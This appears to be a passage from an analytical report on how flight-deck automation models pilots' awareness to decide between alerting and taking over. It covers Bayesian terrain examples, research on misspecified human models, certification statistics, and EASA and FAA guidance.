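Even with the right figures, the machine can make a similar mistake if it counts the same evidence twice. If the missing glance adds no evidence beyond the missed reaction, the probability stays at 0.40 and the machine should alert. If both errors occur together, the true probability is only 0.18, and the loss from taking over is more than five times the loss from alerting.

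Correcting the average does not protect every pilot. Suppose the 30 per cent comes from two equally large groups, quick pilots who fail to react 5 per cent of the time when they are aware, and slow ones who fail 55 per cent of the time. When a pilot fails to react, a machine using the correct average calculates a 0.37 probability that the pilot is unaware, whichever group the pilot belongs to, and gives an alert. That is the right response for a slow pilot, whose true probability is 0.24, but the machine should have taken over from a quick pilot, whose true probability is 0.78.

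### How far a small error can spread

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how accurate a machine's model of human behaviour must be for its inferences to be reliable. They study inferences about what people want rather than what they believe, but both kinds of inference work by looking for the goal or belief that best explains a person's actions.

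Their first result is that when a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, a model can be almost exactly right about the person's behaviour and still lead to a very wrong inference about their goal. In one example, a program infers the goal from a single action, using a model in which the person is noisily rational. The real person fits this model, except that for certain goals they are vastly more likely than the model predicts to choose actions in a tiny interval. An action in that interval is strong evidence for one of those goals, but the program's model does not account for this.

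This construction puts the error exactly where the program happens to look, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. Under a further assumption, they prove a more encouraging result:

average of (inferred goal − true goal)² ≤ (2/c) × average of D(true behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour)

The goal is written as one or more numbers, such as the position of a landing pad. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in the lunar lander study. The constant *c* is larger when the probability of the observed actions falls more sharply as the assumed goal moves away from the best fit. Halving the error in the model of behaviour halves this upper limit on the error in the goal.

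The assumption, called strong log-concavity, rules out sudden reversals. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them choose vanilla. Many human biases satisfy the assumption, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

The researchers tested the result in simulations and with data from ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players did not allow properly for gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then inferred the position of the landing pad using models ranging from a near-perfect player to this imitation. The error shrank as the model got closer to the imitation.

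This is a good reason to keep improving operator models, but it gives little assurance about a particular descent. The researchers pooled the ten players' data, so the "true" human in the test was an average. They also assumed that only one goal fit the data, although many combinations of belief and goal can explain the same action. The limit applies to an average over the situations in which people normally act, so a model could do well on that average and still be badly wrong about the few seconds before a ridge, which hardly any of the data would cover.

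### Lowering confidence when the human stops fitting

A machine can also check for signs that its model is failing. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) does this by treating β, the number that represents how consistently a person chooses the better action, as a measure of how well the model explains the person's actions. A low β may mean only that the person knows something the machine does not.

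The machine starts with about ten possible values of β and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule after every action. For example, suppose the only possible values are β = 3 and β = 0, each with a probability of 0.50. At β = 3, a person facing the choice in the earlier table picks the better action 95 per cent of the time. At β = 0, they choose at random. If the person picks the worse action, the probability of β = 0 rises to 0.91. If they pick the better one, the probability of β = 3 rises only to 0.66. One wrong prediction therefore lowers confidence in the model more than one correct prediction restores it. The machine also gradually discounts old observations, which helps keep the estimate current.

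Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone that had to cross the same space. They compared a drone using their method with one that always relied on its model and one that never did.

- When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew, all three did about equally well.
- When people walked around spilt coffee that the drone did not know about, the drone with adjustable confidence usually kept further away from them and also arrived sooner.
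- When people headed for a goal missing from the drone's list, all three kept similar distances, but the adjustable one was several seconds faster.

The calculation has since become much faster. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) represents a person's possible futures as many simulated particles. Each particle gets a goal and a value of β, drawn according to their current probabilities, and then moves step by step. A graphics processor moves the particles in parallel, about 300 times as fast as an equivalent method on an ordinary processor. This gives 125 predictions a second, and the robot can track several people at once, so it can react quickly when, for example, a shopper stops to look at a phone. But each forecast still assumes that the current probabilities for goals and β will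 stay the same throughout, and someone has to list the possible goals in advance.

When a drone's confidence in its predictions falls, it can give people more room. A machine near a ridge has no equally safe option, because both taking over and doing nothing can be dangerous. Lower confidence would instead move its estimate of the pilot's awareness back towards the prior. In the terrain example, the two signs together are 16 times as likely from an unaware pilot as from an aware one. A machine with low confidence in its model might use the square root of that ratio, 4. The probability of unawareness would then be 0.31 instead of 0.64, and the machine would alert. Alerting is better if aware pilots often fail to react, but worse if the original figures were right.

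The method also detects only behaviour that the model predicts badly. If the pilot suddenly steepened the descent, this would fit neither an aware pilot nor an unaware one, and would suggest that the machine's model, and perhaps its map, was wrong. But a pilot who correctly believes that there is no ridge would carry on descending, as an unaware pilot would. The machine's predictions would keep coming true, so it would become more confident that the pilot's correct belief was false.

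### Operators who adapt to the machine

Fisac and colleagues assume that people do not react to the drone, and the people in their recordings could not have reacted to it. But pilots who fly with the same system every day will learn what it does, so their behaviour will change while programs are modelling it. When Hong and colleagues simulated players who were still learning the lander game, the error in the inferred goal grew with the gap between the learner's behaviour and the expert play the program assumed.

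If pilots learn that looking at the terrain display prevents a takeover, they may start to glance at it whenever a caution sounds, without taking in what it shows. The glance is then no longer evidence of awareness. After a missed reaction and a glance, the machine would calculate a probability of 0.16 that the pilot was unaware, when the correct probability was still 0.40. If a second alert works only half the time, taking over is the better response at 0.40, but the machine would not take over.

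Pilots may also stop trusting the machine. Even if they don't switch it off, they may respond more slowly to its cautions because they expect false alarms. That could raise the share of aware pilots who fail to react from 10 to 30 per cent, which is the error in the reworked example. A machine still using the 10 per cent figure would then take over from more pilots who knew about the ridge, and each needless takeover would give them another reason to distrust it.

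Reliance has the opposite effect, making the system too slow to take over. A pilot who expects the machine to deal with terrain may watch the terrain less. Suppose this raises the share of unaware pilots from 10 to 25 per cent. After a pilot fails to react, the true probability of unawareness would be 0.67, and the machine should take over. Using its old prior of 10 per cent, it would calculate 0.40 and give another alert.

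These figures are invented, and the effects of distrust and reliance could partly cancel out. A machine could re-estimate its probabilities from recent flights, but pilots would then be adapting to a system that was adapting to them. They might find it harder to learn what the machine would do, which would remove one of the main advantages of fixed rules.

### A rule without a model

Because a model of the operator can be wrong in all these ways, a designer may prefer not to use one. But a fixed rule also depends on assumptions about the operator, and these can be less accurate than the model it replaces. In the terrain example, suppose the system takes over from any pilot who ignores a caution for five seconds. If one pilot in ten is unaware to begin with, taking over is the best response only if an unaware pilot is at least 13 times as likely as an aware one to ignore the caution. By the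 designers' own figures, an unaware pilot is only six times as likely to ignore it, and only twice as likely if aware pilots fail to react 30 per cent of the time.

MCAS had an extreme model of this kind. It responded to the sensor reading the same way no matter how often the pilots reversed its commands, as if their corrections provided no evidence about the sensor. Repeated corrections by one pilot are not independent, so 20 of them are not 20 times as informative as one, but MCAS should still have given them some weight.

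MCAS could have detected that at least one sensor was wrong by comparing the left and right readings, without software to estimate the pilots' beliefs. The readings differed by about 20 degrees on one flight and 59 on the other. Auto GCAS's software also has no explicit model of the pilot, but its designers based its timing on tests with pilots. An explicit model running in flight would have to improve on a timing rule like this, and pilots would find its errors harder to anticipate.

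The objection to leaving out the operator model is therefore strongest when nobody has examined the assumptions about operators that the design still makes. Stating those assumptions is not enough if the tests of them are unrealistic. Boeing had stated its assumptions about pilots and simulated the failure, but the simulation left out the shaking control column and conflicting instruments that a real sensor fault would produce.

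## Testing and certifying a system that models its operator

Before a machine may use an operator model to decide whether to overrule a pilot or defer to one, its developer has to show that the model estimates the pilot's beliefs accurately, that decisions based on those estimates are safe, and that crews understand and accept the machine. Evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the others. The robot that Du and colleagues tested identified people's intentions correctly but carried them out badly. Pilots rated CAMA highly, but their ratings did not measure how often it classified deviations correctly.

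### Accuracy, safety and acceptance

An estimate is accurate if pilots turn out to be unaware on about 64 per cent of the occasions when the machine calculates 0.64. To check this, researchers need an independent record of what each pilot believed, which usually means stopping a simulator and asking. Suppose 1,000 pilots each hear one terrain caution, and all the invented probabilities in the terrain example are correct:

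| | Unaware pilots | Aware pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Hear the caution | 100 | 900 |
| Do not react | 60 | 90 |
| Also do not glance, so the machine takes over | 48 | 27 |

The machine takes over 75 times, 27 of them needlessly, and leaves 52 unaware pilots in control. It makes these mistakes even though every estimate is right, so an accurate operator model can still be too dangerous to use.

A trial of this size would barely test the estimate. With 48 unaware pilots among 75, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.75. The machine should take over only if the probability that the pilot is unaware exceeds 0.59. Because the interval extends below that threshold, the trial could not show that taking over was the right choice. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 either side would require about 350 takeovers, and therefore about 4,700 cautions.

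To test the decisions, the developer has to count both needless takeovers and the times the machine wrongly left a pilot in control. The tests must include descents in which the terrain map is wrong and the pilot is right. Otherwise the machine's decisions will be scored as correct whenever they match its own database.

A developer can test whether pilots understand the system by describing a situation and asking them what the system will do next. Acceptance is harder to measure because it changes with experience. Hobbs and Li report that people usually begin by assuming automation is perfect and lose trust quickly after any mistake, so ratings from a first session may be too high. Attitudes to systems people have only imagined are even weaker evidence. Airport Industry-News' *EASA Releases Research Survey on AI Ethics in Aviation* reports that aviation professionals gave eight hypothetical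 uses of AI an average acceptance of 4.4 out of 7.

### Three kinds of human model

Developers can replace some trials with calculation or simulation, but they then need models of the human, the machine and its surroundings. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, consider the human by far the hardest of the three to model. They add that safety analysts have traditionally included operators only as people who limit the effects of a machine's failures, although operators fail too.

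A task-analytic model breaks a job into goals, steps and the order in which people perform them. Saunders and colleagues made one for their engine checklist, listing what each pilot and the aircraft did and marking the steps that nobody would perform if the monitoring pilot collapsed. If engineers write such a model in a formal language, a model checker can try every sequence it allows, including any skipped or repeated steps the engineers have added. It can prove, for example, that the pilot or the machine is always responsible for flying. The proof covers only the behaviour in the model and doesn't show how often pilots depart from it.

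A cognitive architecture is a program that simulates perception, memory, reasoning and movement, using general theories of how people think. Fitts's law, for example, predicts that reaching a control takes longer if the control is small or far away. Another theory divides attention into separate pools for sight and hearing, so a spoken warning competes with a radio call more than a visual warning does. A simulated pilot built on these theories can miss an alert because it is busy, and the developer can simulate thousands of descents to see when this happens. The results are only predictions, and they cover only the descents the developer ran. They also depend on quantities such as workload. Wang and Pinto note that researchers have no agreed formal definition of workload, and that different ways of measuring it can give different results.

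A probabilistic model gives the chance of moving from each state to the next, and a program can use it to calculate the exact chance of a bad outcome. For the terrain example, it would calculate 27 needless takeovers per 1,000 cautions. This result is no more certain than the data behind it, but the program can also show how much it changes with an uncertain input. The hypothetical trial of 20 aware pilots left the share who fail to react anywhere from 1 to 32 per cent, which would give a range of about 3 to 86 needless takeovers per 1,000 cautions.

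If a developer uses the same human model in the machine and in its verification, the simulated pilots will behave just as the machine's model predicts, and the tests will miss the errors that matter most.

### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose a machine completes *n* independent trials without a wrongful takeover. If its true rate of wrongful takeovers is *r*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

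r ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a wrongful takeover, the developer can claim only that the rate of wrongful takeovers is below about one in 1,000. A single wrongful takeover in those trials would raise that limit to about 1.6 in 1,000.

Civil aviation requires far more than this for its most serious failures. Hobbs and Li put the requirement for catastrophic faults in civil avionics at around one in a billion, which engineers normally count per flight hour. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Design guidance allows "hazardous" failures up to about once in 10 million hours and "major" ones up to about once in 100,000, which would take 30 million and 300,000 failure-free hours to show. The amount of testing required for needless takeovers therefore depends on how severe the developer judges them to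 be, and Boeing's assessment of MCAS showed how consequential that judgement can be.

The trials also have to be independent. If 30 pilots fly 100 descents each and wrongful takeovers depend mainly on a pilot's habits, the 3,000 descents provide evidence closer to that of 30 independent trials. Even if no wrongful takeovers occurred, a true rate of almost 10 per cent would remain plausible. The pilots and descents must also resemble those in service. This is particularly difficult to achieve for pilots who are unaware of terrain, because people who know they are in a terrain experiment will look for terrain.

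Testing can reveal a system's faults more easily than it can prove the system is good. The machine in the terrain example takes over needlessly from 3 per cent of aware pilots, so in a test with 100 aware pilots it would have less than a 5 per cent chance of making no needless takeovers.

Developers can reduce what they have to prove by limiting what the operator model controls. In run-time assurance, a simple program supervises a complex one. Hobbs and Li consider this the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers. In the descent towards high ground, the operator model could set the warning and its timing, while the simple program blocked any takeover until the last moments when a climb would still work. This would limit needless takeovers without requiring the developer to prove anything about the operator model. But if the model wrongly classed the pilot as aware, the system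 could withhold a needed climb. To prevent this, the simple program would have to start the climb by itself, and control would then pass by a fixed rule, as in Auto GCAS.

### What European guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, addresses disagreement between pilots and machines in a concept paper of March 2024. The paper is non-binding and covers only systems that use machine learning. It defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval, and sorts systems by how much of it the human keeps. The examples in the last column are illustrative:

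| Level | What the system does | Human authority | In the descent towards high ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Displays the ridge |
| 1B | Supports a decision | Full | Suggests a climb |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts under the human's direction | Full | Levels off, with the pilot able to check and reverse each step |
| 2B, collaboration | Makes some decisions itself under supervision | Partial | Agrees a plan with the pilot and flies part of it |
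| 3A | Acts with a human overseeing it | Limited, after an alert | Climbs, with the pilot able to override only when safety requires it |
| 3B | Acts without a human | None | Flies with no pilot involved |

In cooperation, the machine helps the pilot towards the pilot's own goal, and the designer fixes in advance who does what. In collaboration, the two work towards a shared goal and can reassign tasks as they go. EASA's example is a descent in which the machine manages the speed and the pilot manages the aircraft's attitude. No task belongs to both at once. This rule would forbid what happened on the Interflug A310, where the captain and the autopilot were both controlling the pitch. The rule works only if the pilot and the machine both keep track of who has each task.

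EASA gives each system a single level, based on the most it can do. At Level 2 the human must be able to intervene in every decision, which an unconscious pilot cannot do. A machine that normally discusses its plans with the pilot but can fly alone if the pilot collapses would therefore probably be Level 3, which the 2024 paper does not cover. Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, so it would have no level.

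For collaborating systems, EASA sets objectives that come close to requiring an operator model. The system should be able to

- represent the situation, including the state of the human, and support a picture that both share;
- recognise when the human's strategy is worse than an alternative, argue for the alternative, and respond if the human rejects it;
- diagnose an abnormal situation, including faults in its own data, and act on the human's arguments;
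- detect poor decisions when time is short, and alert and assist the human;
- notice from the human's replies and actions that a spoken message has been misunderstood.

The objective on poor decisions is the most demanding. EASA points out that a decision can be judged only against the information available to the person making it. The machine therefore has to estimate what the pilot knew. EASA suggests looking at the phase of flight, the pace of the pilot's inputs and stress in the pilot's voice, but these are signs of haste or strain and would not show whether the pilot knows about the ridge.

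EASA also wants the system to be able to change its picture of the situation at the human's request. This would help a pilot who knows that the terrain map is wrong, but it would also let a mistaken pilot remove a real ridge from the system's picture. The objective includes no test for telling the two requests apart. The objectives on teamwork also do not specify how accurate the system's estimates of the human must be. EASA acknowledges that current technology may not be able to meet some of its objectives.

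The 2024 paper covers only models that stay fixed after approval. It would not cover an operator model that re-estimated its probabilities from recent flights to keep up with pilots who were adapting to it. The developer would have to choose between a fixed model that may go out of date and an updating model that could not be approved under this guidance.

### The European rules in late 2026

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal responds to the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, and contains draft specifications for using AI safely in aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the consultation would last three months and that a second proposal in 2026 would apply the framework to each area of aviation. EASA's 2026 paper, written for a September conference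 of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, still describes the first as a proposal and does not mention a second.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds Level 3, which includes operations with a remote or absent human. It also adds symbolic AI, which uses explicit logic and rules, so monitors like the one Ahrenbach proposed may be covered. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows this phase of guidance and rulemaking continuing until 2027.

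In its September paper, EASA warns that putting a human in the loop is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal operations, and who is responsible for a decision when automation is advanced. Boeing's simulation of MCAS did not answer the question about the human's role.

### The FAA on assurance and authority

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes AI that has finished learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn. It favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. It also warns against personifying AI, because responsibility should stay with people. The roadmap treats AI as a tool, whereas EASA's guidance refers to human-AI teams.

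General US flight rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. In an emergency, the pilot may break any of those rules as far as the emergency requires. Airliner design rules require equipment to behave predictably and to let the crew intervene. An operator model makes predictability harder to show. If the system's response to the same control input depends on where the pilot looked ten seconds earlier, the crew may not be able to predict it, even if engineers can explain it afterwards.

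The FAA's human factors work also extends beyond the cockpit to AI in the agency's own systems, which Smith, Roth and colleagues (2025) address in *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. After the 737 MAX accidents, Congress demanded realistic pilot response times. That demand is more relevant to an operator model, because such a model also depends on how quickly pilots react.

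### Flying with one pilot

US and European rules require at least two pilots on large passenger jets. EASA has studied letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. The study concluded in 2025 that there was not enough evidence that this would be as safe as current two-pilot operation. The concerns included incapacitation, fatigue and the loss of cross-checking between pilots. EASA's 2024 concept paper on AI uses a virtual co-pilot in a reduced crew as its example of collaboration, although EASA's airline rules do not allow such an operation.

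A smaller crew strengthens the case for an operator model because the second pilot now does much of what the model would do, such as noticing that a colleague has misread a display or stopped responding. Saunders and colleagues point out that one pilot could become incapacitated while the other was resting or on a break. The machine would then have to act without supervision and explain what it had done when the other pilot returned.

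The machine would also have less evidence about a pilot flying alone, who has little reason to talk. When there are two pilots, they tell each other what they intend, and a machine that processes speech can use what they say.

Lone pilots may also be more likely to miss something. Suppose the share who are unaware of the terrain rises from 10 to 20 per cent and the other figures stay the same. A pilot who fails to react to the caution then has a 0.60 probability of being unaware, just above the switching point of 0.59. If the machine takes over without waiting for a glance, it will do so needlessly 80 times in every 1,000 cautions instead of 27. It will also take over from 120 of the 200 unaware pilots. A second pilot could recognise a needless takeover and help to reverse it, but a lone pilot would have to do both while the machine was treating that pilot's judgement as unreliable.
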